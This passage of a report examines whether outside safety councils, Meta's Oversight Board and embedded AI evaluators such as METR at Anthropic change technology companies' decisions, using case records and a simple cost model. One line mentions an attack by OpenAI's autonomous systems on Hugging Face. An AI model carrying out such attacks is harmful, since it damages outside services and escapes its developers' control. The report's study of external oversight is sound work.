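# Do external safety advisory councils change technology companies' decisions?

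## What outside safety councils are and how to tell whether they change a decision

An outside safety council is a group of non-employees whom a technology company asks for advice on the harm its products might do. Facebook set one up in 2009, mainly to advise on children's safety. Other social media firms, Google and the police-equipment maker Axon followed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had one for mental health since 2025. Members tend to be academics, clinicians and heads of charities. A few councils have real powers, but most can only advise the people who make the decisions.

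It is hard to tell whether outside safety councils change what companies do, because a company has the same reason to announce that it listened whether or not it did, and advisers who gave up their time have their own reasons to believe that it did.

### Four kinds of body

In this report, an advisory council is a group of outsiders whom a company consults on safety and whose advice it is free to reject. Facebook (2009), for example, announced a Safety Advisory Board of five online-safety organisations that would serve "in a consultative capacity". An oversight body has at least one formal power over the company. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which Meta (then Facebook) created and funds. Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts.

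A board committee is made up of the company's own directors, so it is part of the company but outside its management. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back the release of a model. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation with access inside an AI company to test its models or safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models, took up this role at Anthropic in October 2026.

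| Body | Who convenes it | What it can decide | What it can publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | The company | Nothing | Whatever its terms with the company allow | The company |
| The Oversight Board | Meta founded it; the Board picks its own cases | Whether particular posts stay up | Its rulings and recommendations, which Meta must answer in public | Meta can decline to fund it further, but cannot take back money already committed |
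| Board committee | The company's board | Whatever the board delegates to it | Usually little | The board |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | Nothing | Its findings, usually after the company has removed confidential material | The company |

The right to publish may matter as much as the power to decide, which gets most of the attention. The terms for publishing vary a good deal, even between the same two organisations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication outright. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a veto would have left no published review in which to report it.

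METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published sixteen days later, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers saw less evidence than before. But METR could share its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings relied on that material, which gave readers a much better idea of what they were not seeing.

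Researchers outside the companies want more than this. In September 2026 over 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, that companies redact only temporarily and on narrow grounds, and that evaluators have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. Separately, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

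OpenAI's version, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026, drew the same objection. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

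A company can also dismiss its advisory council. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which is also true of every advisory council and the company it advises.

### From Facebook's board to OpenAI's council

The table lists the better-known bodies in order. It is a selection and not a census.

| Date | Body | What came before |
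|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Facebook's Safety Advisory Board | Pressure from state attorneys general over sex offenders on the site |
| February 2016 | Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | Years of complaints about harassment |
| April 2018 | Axon's AI ethics board | No single scandal; Axon was adding AI to its police cameras |
| November 2018 | Facebook announces the Oversight Board | The Cambridge Analytica data scandal; violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar |
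| March 2019 | Google's external advisory council on AI, which Google closed within ten days | Staff protests over AI work for the Pentagon |
| March 2020 | TikTok's Content Advisory Council | Suspicion in Washington about censorship and Chinese ownership |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | A lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |

By this count, six of the seven followed public trouble. The count alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because large platforms are in trouble so often that almost any founding date would follow some. Descriptions of the bodies from the time and since are better evidence. AP's *Facebook creates online safety board* (2009) presented Facebook's board as protection against online predators, then immediately described the company's 2008 agreement with the attorneys general of 49 states. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential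 Institution*, a report on its first five years, opens with Cambridge Analytica and Myanmar. The link to public trouble is looser for OpenAI, which had been informally consulting some of its future members earlier in 2025.

Embedded evaluation also fits the pattern. NPR attributes Altman's promise to alarm after an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

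A council's influence is harder to detect when a company sets it up during a scandal, because prosecutors, journalists and the company's own staff are already pressing for change. If the company then changes something, the council is one of several possible causes.

### Four questions to ask of any change

The later sections put the same four questions to each case:

1. Did the advice arrive before the decision?
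2. Did the decision then move towards the advice?
3. Did following the advice cost the company something?
4. Can other causes explain the change?

A council changes a company's decisions only if it has counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the advice. An adoption rate, the share of recommendations that someone counts as carried out, does not measure this. Suppose a council makes ten recommendations and the company carries out eight. If the company had already planned all eight, the adoption rate is 80% but the council had no influence. This can happen without bad faith, because advisers learn what a company is willing to do and ask for that, and companies bring them questions that are still undecided or that matter little to the company.

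The questions can be applied to Facebook's first board, which had a task and a visible result. In 2009, Facebook announced that the board would first oversee an overhaul of the safety pages in Facebook's Help Center. Four months later, Facebook and the board jointly announced a new Safety Center (Facebook, 2010).

But the company had decided on the overhaul before the board began work, so the advice can only have affected what the pages contained. Checking whether it did would require a draft from before the board saw it. The company also gave up little, because guidance for parents and teachers does not change what strangers can do on the site or what the site earns. Another possible cause, the agreement with the attorneys general, was nearly two years old by then. The board may well have improved the pages, but nothing in the episode shows that it led Facebook to make a different decision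 about its product.

The test is strict and will miss some cases, such as when an executive drops an idea because the council would hate it, which leaves no trace. The answer to the third question doesn't have to be yes, since advice that costs little to follow can still be good. But when a company gives up money to do what its advisers asked, it is much less likely that the company was going to do it anyway.

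### When a company follows advice it dislikes

The following model is this reference's own simplification. Let *c* be what it costs the company to follow a piece of advice, after subtracting any benefit the company itself sees in it. Let *p* be the chance that people outside learn that the company ignored the advice, and *h* the loss to the company if they do. A company that cares only about expected losses follows advice it dislikes when

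*c* < *p* × *h*.

In an invented example, a messaging app lets strangers write to users under 18, and its advisers want this turned off by default. The change would cost the company $4 million a year. If the public found out that the company had overruled its own child-safety experts, that would cost the company $50 million in the same year. Under a confidentiality agreement, the company puts the chance of discovery at 5%, so the expected loss from ignoring the advice is $2.5 million. That is less than $4 million, so the company keeps the default. If the advisers were free to publish their advice, the chance of discovery would rise to 60% and the expected loss to $30 million, and the company would turn the messages off by default.

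Publicity doesn't help if the advisers object to a product that brings in $80 million a year. The company would keep the product even if discovery were certain, because it can lose at most $50 million. On these assumptions, a right to publish can win small and medium-sized concessions, but the company will keep a central product unless something stronger than embarrassment, such as a court or a regulator, raises *h*.

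The term *h* covers only the extra loss from having overruled advisers, because the company would suffer the damage from the harm itself with or without a council. The company also controls much of *p* through confidentiality terms and its choice of questions. It can avoid the calculation altogether by not asking, since nobody can accuse it of ignoring advice it never received. Individual employees make these decisions, and a product manager whose bonus depends on growth may feel all of *c* and very little of *h*.

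Advice can also work when *p* is zero, because advisers sometimes know things that the company does not. Suppose a psychologist explains that the wording of an alert will make a distressed teenager hide the phone. A company that wants the alert to work will rewrite it, even if nobody outside hears about it. In the model, the company had misjudged *c* by counting the change as a cost when it was a gain. Childnet, one of the five organisations on Facebook's first board, offered this kind of knowledge from 14 years of work with children.

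This second route depends on the advisers telling the company something new, which requires them to see the product. With advanced AI, the company usually knows far more than they do. Anthropic says one purpose of its evaluator programme is to close that gap in understanding. Information also has little effect when the company already understands the harm and is making money from it.

If advisers influence companies mostly by informing them, useful changes should occur even where everything is confidential, and most should cost the company little. If they do so mostly by applying pressure, the changes should occur mainly where the advice is public.

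### The charge of "ethics washing"

Critics have long suspected that the real purpose of such bodies is to make companies look responsible. This is usually called "ethics washing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), an early text on the subject, credits the term to a talk by Chris Marsden in May of that year. Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. His example was a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, kept stressing how ethical the company was. When asked to take responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people was shared without a legal basis, the speaker blamed the British government.

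One panel is weak evidence, and Wagner called the piece a provocation. The piece is more useful for its six minimum criteria for taking an ethics initiative seriously. The initiative should involve the people affected early and regularly, allow for independent outside oversight, explain its decisions, justify its choice of standards, leave fundamental rights in place, and say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Wagner was therefore asking for an outside body. An advisory council can meet the demand for participation, but it is much less clear that it meets the demand for oversight.

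Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of 52 experts whom the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports his view that technology firms fund ethics research to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation. According to Metzinger (2019), 23 of the experts came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that industry members pushed to delete the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the guidelines would rule out, and that neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

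That is good evidence that companies can soften a group's advice when they hold enough of its seats. It is weaker evidence that the guidelines delayed binding law, because the European Union passed a binding AI Act in 2024 and nobody can say whether it would have come sooner without them. In his op-ed, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he is "not proud", but also "the best in the world on the subject".

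In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) replied that the critics had started to treat ethics itself as a façade, as if moral philosophy consisted only of ethics boards and company principles. Bietti was defending moral inquiry, however, and says plainly that this defence does not commit anyone to a particular governance structure, which leaves open whether the boards do any good.

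Even if a company sets up a council purely for its reputation, as critics claim, the council gives it something new to lose. A well-known psychiatrist who resigns in protest, or who tells a newspaper that the company overruled her, can do damage that a stranger's complaint cannot. In the model, launching the council raises *h*, and more famous members raise it further.

This seems right but incomplete, because *p* has to be high as well. A company that wants credit for having a council without being constrained by it can publicise the members' names and keep their advice confidential. Whether a council changes decisions therefore depends rather little on the founders' motives and more on the terms on which members may speak. The value of *h* also changes after the launch, because attention moves on and a new owner may not care about the old promise, as when Elon Musk dissolved Twitter's council.

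Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, list what consultation needs to be more than "window dressing": broad representation, substantial money, shared data, safeguards for independence, and a resolve to take advice seriously "despite inevitable commercial costs and pressures". Both sit on the Oversight Board and are hardly neutral, but the list is sensible. Outsiders can check most of these conditions when a council opens, but they can't check the company's resolve until the advisers have asked for something that would lose the company money.

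## What social media companies bring to their safety councils

Advisers can influence a costly decision only if the company consults them before making it. Social media companies have mostly consulted their safety councils on help pages, tools for users and the wording of rules. None of the documented changes that companies or journalists link to these councils altered how a platform ranks posts, attracts users or makes money.

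The councils' stated tasks are rarely the obstacle to influencing company decisions. Facebook and Twitter described their councils' tasks in broad terms at launch. Pappas (2020), in *Introducing the TikTok Content Advisory Council*, did the same for TikTok's American business, as did Snap (2022) for Snapchat. For Twitch, Amazon's game-streaming site, NBC New York's *Twitch terminates all members of its Safety Advisory Council* (2024) quotes the description from a company web page.

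| Council | Size | Members | Stated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, December 2009 | 5 organisations | Online-safety groups, four American and one British | Review safety resources, help develop new ones, advise on good practice |
| Twitter, February 2016 | More than 40 organisations and experts | Safety advocates, academics, grassroots and community groups | Give input on products, policies and programmes |
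| TikTok (US), March 2020 | 7 people, with about a dozen planned | Mostly academics and technology-policy specialists | Advise on content moderation policies and practices |
| Twitch, May 2020 | 9 people | Industry experts, streamers and moderators | Advise on new policies, on safety and moderation features, and on protecting marginalised groups |
| Snap, rebuilt in October 2022 | 18 people | 15 professionals and 3 young adults | Give guidance "on all things safety" |

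The remits of Twitter's and Snap's councils could cover almost any product decision that affects safety. Facebook's board had a narrower remit, centred on educational material, but it also included general advice on safety.

Several councils grew. Twitter's had almost 100 member organisations by the time it closed, according to Amnesty International (2022). Music In Africa reported in *TikTok launches sub-Saharan Africa Safety Advisory Council* that TikTok has added nine regional councils. In November 2026, Snap announced a new board of 20 people, with seven members staying on and 13 joining for a three-year term.

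In May 2024 Twitch ended the contracts of everyone on its safety council and told them that the council would now consist mainly of Twitch Ambassadors, users the company picks for their good influence on the community. The old council included Sameer Hinduja, who co-directs a cyberbullying research centre. PC Gamer's *Twitch is replacing members on its Safety Advisory Council for Twitch Ambassadors* lists Emma Llansó, a free-expression specialist, and a streamer called Zizaran among the other members.

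A Twitch spokesperson said that the new format would bring in more voices, since the ambassador programme has over 180 streamers. That may well be right, and streamers know things about harassment on Twitch that professors don't. But streamers need Twitch for their audience, and often for their income, so they risk more than professors do when they give the company unwelcome advice.

### How a consultation runs

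The company calls the meetings and usually picks the subjects. Facebook set its board's first job in the same announcement that named the members. Before the members of TikTok's council had met, Pappas announced that they would begin with misinformation and election interference. Snap planned to open with an overview of Family Center, its new tool for parents, and a preview of its plans for Safer Internet Day, an annual awareness campaign. In WHYY's *Musk's Twitter disbands its Trust and Safety advisory group*, Alex Holmes, a member of Twitter's council, said that members gave advice "when consulted by Twitter staff". FOSI's *Antigone Davis*, a short biography of Meta's global head of safety, credits her with leading the work of Facebook's board.

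Members can bring up their own subjects. Snap says it wants its current board to identify issues that the company may be missing. But members can't easily bring up a product that nobody outside the company has heard of.

John Carr, a British child-safety campaigner, raised this problem in *Facebook's Safety Advisory Board*, a HuffPost UK column from about 2013. He wondered how much time the board had spent on two recent products that mattered to Facebook's business: Sponsored Stories, which turned users' activity into advertisements for their friends, and Graph Search, which made it easier to search what people had shared. Carr argued that almost every Facebook project would affect teenagers because so many of them used the site. He asked what the board had advised and how much of that advice Facebook had followed, but outsiders had no way to find out.

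Little is public about the documents council members see. None of the companies promised them internal research or test results in its launch announcement. TikTok came closest. A week before presenting its council, it had announced a Transparency Center where outside experts could learn about its moderation and code, but Pappas did not say that council members would get special access.

Safety councils also have little meeting time. *Our First Trust & Safety Council Summit* describes how Twitter brought 35 council members from 13 countries to San Francisco for two days of sessions on policies, products and programmes. Two days is long by the standards of these bodies. Snap's board was to meet three times a year. If a meeting lasted three hours, the board's 18 members would have an average of ten minutes each to speak, even if staff took up none of the time.

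Companies differ most in how early they consult their councils. Twitter's *Our continued collaboration with trusted partners* reported that the company had engaged its council on thirteen projects "early in the development process" over the past year. Meta's *Building products with partnership and accountability* describes a separate council, set up in 2021, that advises on virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses throughout their development. TikTok, by contrast, updated its community guidelines shortly before it presented its council. Snap had already built Family Center when it gave its rebuilt board an overview of the tool.

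Confidentiality limits what outsiders learn about these councils. According to Carr, some or all members of Facebook's board had to sign agreements not to discuss its business with outsiders. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, left the board within a year. Its founder, James Steyer, had applauded Facebook for creating the board. Carr later quoted him as saying that when his organisation disagreed with Facebook on privacy, "they wanted us to keep it quiet". The quotation is second-hand and Carr gives no reply from Facebook, but it describes how confidentiality can protect a company from public criticism by its advisers. Meta's headset council is even more private, because the company lists only members who have chosen to identify themselves.

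There is a case for some secrecy. A company will not show an unreleased feature to people who might describe it to a competitor or a reporter, and advisers who could comment only on released features would be too late to affect the release. Members may also speak more frankly in private. But the usual confidentiality agreements seem to cover the advice as well as the product, and to keep the advice secret even after the product is released.

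Safety councils are weakest at the last step, the company's response. When Facebook, Twitter, TikTok and Snap launched their councils, they did not promise to answer the advice, even privately. The staff who deal with a council may reply if they are conscientious, but the council, unlike the Oversight Board, is not entitled to a reply.

Companies mention their councils when they talk to officials. Facebook told Congress that its board provided independent advice, according to Carr. TikTok told the State of California in a filing that it continuously consults its regional councils. Snap listed its board among its safety initiatives at a meeting with the European Union's child-safety programme, recorded in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with Snap 24th March 2026* (2026). In each case, the company told officials that it has advisers but not what those advisers recommended.

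### The complaint of 2019

Consultation can lapse without anyone formally ending it, as happened with Twitter's council. In August 2019 several members wrote to the company's leaders that it was no longer listening to them, and Wired published the letter. Engadget's *Twitter's Trust and Safety advisors say the company isn't listening* (2019) reported that members had received no advance notice of changes to policies or products and that some had waited months for replies. Gizmodo's *Twitter's safety consultants say the platform's ghosting* (2019) reported that some members had received updates while others had "heard absolutely nothing" that year from their regional contacts.

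Nick Pickles, Twitter's director for public policy strategy, replied to Gizmodo that the company had already been discussing with members how to work with them better. He said the company had heard in those conversations that a single small group was not representative enough.

Twitter then reorganised the council. In *Strengthening our Trust and Safety Council*, it promised a broader membership and four groups, each with its own subject, to allow deeper discussions. It also planned temporary working groups, including one on its rules against dehumanising language. The thirteen projects came after the reorganisation, so consultation had apparently recovered.

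This is the clearest case of one of these councils getting what it asked for, and it happened after the members' complaint became public. That fits the idea that publicity makes companies more likely to follow advice, but it is not conclusive, because if Pickles was right, Twitter was already planning changes when the letter leaked. Twitter also gave up very little, since it agreed to consult more people more often but still chose what to consult them about.

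### What the councils changed

In their *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), sixteen former members wrote that the council gave independent advice on policies, practices and products but never decided what should happen to particular posts or accounts. It also had no say in how Twitter dealt with illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, or in how much it invested in doing so. The members had a reason to stress these limits, since Elon Musk had just amplified claims blaming some of them for Twitter's failures on child abuse. But Holmes also said the council was never a decision-making body, and Twitter had only ever presented it as a source of advice.

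The test is therefore whether the advice changed decisions at Twitter and the other companies. Public sources link four changes to the councils. The first is Facebook's Safety Center of 2010. The second and third are a Twitter setting that lets users hide replies to their tweets and Twitter's rules about manipulated media, such as doctored videos. Minshall said in an interview, Cybersmile's *Twitter's Head of Public Policy Katy Minshall Talks Safety* (2021), that Twitter had received the council's feedback on both. The fourth is Safety Mode, which blocks accounts for seven days if they send a user insults or repeated, uninvited replies (Twitter, *Introducing Safety Mode*, 2021). The council advised on it during development, according to Silicon Republic (2022).

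| Change | Kind | Did the advice come first? | Did the decision move towards it? | Did it cost the company much? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Safety Center | Help resource | Only for the content | Unknown | No | Agreement with state attorneys general |
| Twitter's hidden replies | User control | Unclear | Unknown | Probably not | Years of complaints about harassment |
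| Twitter's rules on manipulated media | Wording of rules | Unclear | Unknown | Probably not | Public worry about faked videos |
| Twitter's Safety Mode | User control | Apparently | Unknown | Probably not | Years of complaints about harassment |

None of the accounts of these changes includes the members' advice, so the second question can't be answered for any of them. The members would count as having advised on Safety Mode's development whether they proposed it, improved it, or told Twitter that it was a distraction from something more useful.

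The evidence for these four cases is also thin. For the Safety Center, hidden replies and the rules on manipulated media, the only evidence is Twitter's own statement crediting the council. Silicon Republic gives no source for its account of Safety Mode. Twitter is also the only source for the thirteen projects and for the claim that feedback "directly informed our approach on several products". That claim is modest, since "several" implies that the feedback did not have this effect on all thirteen.

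There is even less evidence that the other councils changed decisions. Twitch's members advised on its nudity rules and on "hate raids", in which crowds of accounts flood a streamer's chat with abuse, but NBC New York's report doesn't connect any particular change to their advice. TikTok's statements about its councils are general. Snap said it had developed Family Center with outside help and planned to consult its new board in a similar way on later products. Meta's *Safety policies* says that its safety advisers, youth advisers and others "help inform" its technologies and policies, which could mean that their advice changed a product or only that Meta met with them.

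Changes like Safety Mode may still matter a great deal to someone receiving hundreds of insults a day. But a user control helps those who find it and turn it on, and doesn't change the rest of the product. The company goes on recommending the same posts to everyone else.

Twitter was sometimes willing to reduce activity on the site. In the same interview, Minshall described a prompt that asked people to read an article before sharing it. She said that 33% more people then read the article and 50% fewer shared it. Such a prompt is much closer to the core of a social network than a help page is. But Minshall mentioned it in answer to a different question, not as one of the updates on which the council had given feedback. The council may still have discussed it, but the example mainly shows that a company can make such a change for its own reasons.

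The best evidence about large decisions comes from Meta in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme and drop many restrictions on what users could say about immigration and gender. Meta's Safety Advisory Council, the successor to Facebook's 2009 board, wrote to the company that it had not been consulted. According to MediaPost's *Safety Council To Meta*, the council thought this set "a troubling precedent". It also objected to Meta's plan to stop looking proactively for harmful but legal posts, arguing that this would leave reporting them to the users they hurt most. But the council also praised Meta's efforts against the worst illegal content, as Engadget's *Meta Safety Advisory Council says the company's moderation changes prioritize politics* notes.

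A second group, the Meta civil rights advisory group (2025), had the same experience. Its members, outside experts whom Meta had convened for years to advise on how its policies affect marginalised communities, told Zuckerberg they were "shocked and disappointed" that Meta had not consulted the group or its members. The decision directly concerned both groups' fields.

The failure came at the first of the four questions. Meta made and announced the decision before its advisers could comment, so the council could only protest afterwards. A company might skip consultation because it is in a hurry, wants to prevent a leak, or expects its advisers to object and doesn't want the objection on record. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applied here.

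The four changes were probably all easy for the companies to make. That would be expected if advisers mostly inform companies, but also if the companies brought their councils only questions whose answers would be easy to act on. Meta's conduct in 2025 suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

### Why members serve, and what they may have achieved in private

Twitch paid its advisers, but Snap's were unpaid and Holmes described Twitter's as volunteers. Many advisers had professional reasons to take part. Michael Rich, a paediatrician on Snap's board, said that Snapchat was how his teenage patients talked to each other. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called children's use of social media a "massive online experiment" and wanted to help make it safer. Will Gardner, the head of Childnet, looked forward to "advising and influencing" one of the world's most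 popular social networks. A small charity could plausibly do more good by talking to the people who run such a network than by handing out leaflets.

Some council members already had a relationship with the company and wanted to formalize it. ConnectSafely, a non-profit that advises parents and teenagers, had been advising Facebook since 2006. Its co-director, Anne Collier, said she hoped to look out for the safety and privacy of younger users. Dawn Nunziato, the law professor who chaired TikTok's council, said she joined because the company had shown it was open to feedback.

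Members also report that companies listened. Twitter's recap quotes a partner in India who was happy to belong to a group "which gets heard", and a founding member who claimed to have helped influence positive change for over a decade. These testimonials are weak evidence because Twitter chose which ones to print. Members' willingness to return is stronger evidence. Seven members of Snap's unpaid board agreed to serve again in 2026, including Rich and Holmes, who had previously spent years on Twitter's council. Busy people don't usually give up their time for meetings they think are pointless, though they may have other reasons to stay, such as contacts, standing in their field and, at Snap, possible support for their organisations' programmes.

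The strongest point in the members' favour is that the public might never see their best work. Suppose a company shows its council a feature that would suggest teenagers' accounts to adults nearby. The members are appalled, and the company drops it. The company doesn't want to announce that it considered the idea, and the members have signed an agreement not to mention it. The public record would then include minor results of the council's work, such as a new help page, but not the decision to drop the feature.

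The councils may have had influence that the record doesn't show, so it would be wrong to conclude that they achieved nothing. But this possibility isn't evidence that they achieved much, because a council with no influence would leave the same record. Former members are the people most likely to settle the question. Those who have spoken publicly mostly say they were ignored, but people who leave in anger are not a fair sample, because satisfied members have less reason to talk.

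Companies could make this much easier to judge without revealing their plans. A year after releasing Safety Mode, Twitter could have published its council's advice on the feature, with the date of the advice and the design at that time. That would have answered the first two questions.

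## What Meta's Oversight Board can and cannot decide

In January 2025, Meta was free to change its rules without consulting its safety advisers and to ignore their protest afterwards. It has stronger obligations to the Oversight Board, whose rulings it has promised to carry out and whose recommendations it must answer. Meta appears to have followed every ruling so far. But nearly all the rulings concern individual posts, and the Board cannot make binding decisions about how Meta's products work.

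### From appeal to compliance

The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) lists its powers, and the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) set out the procedure.

A user whose post Meta removes must first appeal to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision, the user has 15 days to take the case to the Board. Someone who reported a post that Meta then left up can do the same. Meta can also refer cases it considers "significant and difficult", but the Board can refuse them. In the second half of 2024, Meta referred seven cases and the Board took four, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024*.

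A committee of Board members chooses the cases by majority vote. Under the Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), it looks for cases that could set a precedent and that affect a substantial number of people. Even a well-argued appeal therefore has to involve a post that is an example of a wider problem.

If the committee takes her case, a panel of five members hears it, at least one of them from the region the post mainly affects. The Board does not publish their names. They receive her statement, Meta's history of the case and Meta's reasons, and they can consult outside experts or put more questions to Meta. Meta can decline to answer on several grounds, including that it thinks the panel doesn't reasonably need the information. All five members must vote. The rest of the Board then reads the draft decision, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

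Once the Board publishes its ruling, Meta has seven days to carry it out by restoring the post, removing it or putting a warning screen over it. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way, if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity. Only these requirements are binding, and Meta need not carry them out if doing so would break the law. The Board can't take cases where its decision could expose the company to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. It can add recommendations to a ruling, which Meta must answer within 60 days but may reject.

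The committee has up to 90 days to choose a case, and the panel then aims to rule within 90 days of the announcement. With Meta's seven days added, the protester could wait more than six months even if everyone keeps to the schedule, by which time the protest will probably be over. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review* (2024) had a tighter target of 90 days from the appeal. An expedited procedure takes at most 30 days, but the Board can use it only if Meta asks for it or consents.

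### How many cases the Board hears

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026). Users have sent it far more appeals. Gizmodo reported over a million for 2022, when the Board published 12 decisions. For 2023, Gadget Blog's *Meta’s Oversight Board made just 53 decisions in 2023* gives 398,597 appeals and 53 decisions, or about 7,500 appeals per decision.

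Those two years alone produced at least 1.4 million appeals. The 200 decisions from the Board's whole history equal about 0.014% of that number. The true share is lower, because the calculation leaves out appeals from every other year and because some decisions began with a referral from Meta rather than a user's appeal.

A supreme court can settle many disputes while hearing only a low share of them, because lower courts have to follow its rulings in similar cases. Meta has to apply a Board ruling only to identical posts, and only where it judges that it can.

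The Board overturned Meta in nine of its 12 decisions in 2022, according to Gizmodo. The Board looks for cases where something may have gone wrong, so this doesn't show that Meta gets three quarters of all its decisions wrong. Gizmodo also reports that Meta itself concluded that its original decision was mistaken in another 32 cases the Board was considering that year. Users who appeal to the Board have already lost an appeal to Meta, so the prospect of a Board review seems to make the company look again, and more carefully. This gives the Board real influence, but only over decisions about single posts.

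Meta says it has implemented all of the Oversight Board's decisions, and the Board agrees in its five-year report that the company has kept its promise. Bickert (2021) announced in *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*, on the day of the first rulings in January 2021, that Facebook had already restored the posts in three cases. Both parties have an interest in a good record, but the Board would have good reason to protest if Meta defied it, and a user who had won would notice if the post was not restored.

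The model in the first section predicts this compliance. Restoring one post has almost no effect on Meta's interests, while a refusal would be easy to see because the ruling is public. Meta's perfect record on such decisions doesn't tell us what it would do if a ruling seriously hurt its interests. The closest thing to a test is the case of Donald Trump.

### The ruling on Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, while rioters were attacking the US Capitol, Trump posted a video on Facebook and Instagram. He told the rioters to go home, but also said, "We love you. You're very special." He then posted a written statement on Facebook calling his supporters "great patriots". Facebook removed both posts and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. Two weeks later, with Trump out of office, Facebook referred its own decision to the Board. It asked whether the indefinite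 suspension had been right and requested recommendations on how to suspend political leaders.

The Board received 9,666 public comments and a statement on Trump's behalf, which argued that both posts had called for peace. It also asked Facebook 46 questions. The company declined to answer seven and only partly answered two others. According to the Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), Facebook did not say how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, whether it had studied its design choices in relation to the riot, or whether suspending an account affects advertisers' ability to target that account's followers. The Board therefore had to judge Trump's posts without knowing how far Facebook's ranking had spread them.

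In May the Board upheld the suspension. It found that both posts praised people engaged in violence and that the risk of more violence had justified Facebook's action. But Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and the company had given no criteria for ending this one. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty and justify it under rules that applied to other users too. It refused to choose the penalty itself, and wrote that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the Board.

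Facebook replied the same day that it would now decide on a clear and proportionate response (Clegg, 2021, *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*). In June it suspended Trump for two years, counted from 7 January. It said it would consult experts about the risk to public safety before letting him back, and would extend the suspension if the risk was still serious (Clegg, 2021, *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*). Facebook also published rules for public figures who incite or celebrate violence during civil unrest, with suspensions of one month to two years. The Board noted that Facebook had met its deadline with months to spare. Trump returned to both platforms in early 2023.

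This is better evidence of influence than anything in the record of the safety councils. Facebook had left the suspension open-ended for four months, then set a term within about a month of the ruling, and its response was close to what the Board had demanded. Other pressure doesn't explain the timing very well, since politicians and the press had been arguing about the ban since January.

It is less clear whether this hurt the company much. Trump had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram, so the decision was bound to anger many people. But Facebook kept the suspension it had wanted, chose the new length itself and reserved the right to extend it. It may also have welcomed the board's involvement. Clegg wrote that Facebook "shouldn't be making so many decisions about content by ourselves", which is a respectable argument for outside oversight, but also what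 a company would say if it wanted to share the blame for a divisive decision.

The Board's recommendations in the case were not binding, but at least one coincided with a substantial policy change. In its reply, *Case on former President Trump's suspension from Facebook*, Meta dropped its 2019 presumption that anything politicians say is inherently of public interest. It promised to treat their posts like anyone else's when deciding whether a post that broke the rules was newsworthy enough to stay up.

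Meta was less forthcoming about its own product. The Board had asked for a comprehensive review of how Facebook, including its design choices, might have contributed to the false story of a stolen election. Meta classed its response as "implementing in part". It said that it regularly reviewed its policies, would cooperate with official investigations and had formed a research partnership with nearly 20 outside academics. These steps are useful, but they are not the review the Board had asked for.

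The Board depends heavily on Meta for its facts. During the case, Facebook told the Board that it had never used the newsworthiness exemption for Trump's posts, and the Board repeated this in its ruling. The company later discovered that it had used the exemption in 2019, for a rally video in which Trump mocked a man's weight, and published a correction. The mistake probably made no difference to the outcome, but the Board had no way to catch it. Meta found it only because it was collecting data to answer the Board's recommendations, which is a point in favour of requiring an answer.

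### The first ruling on a permanent ban

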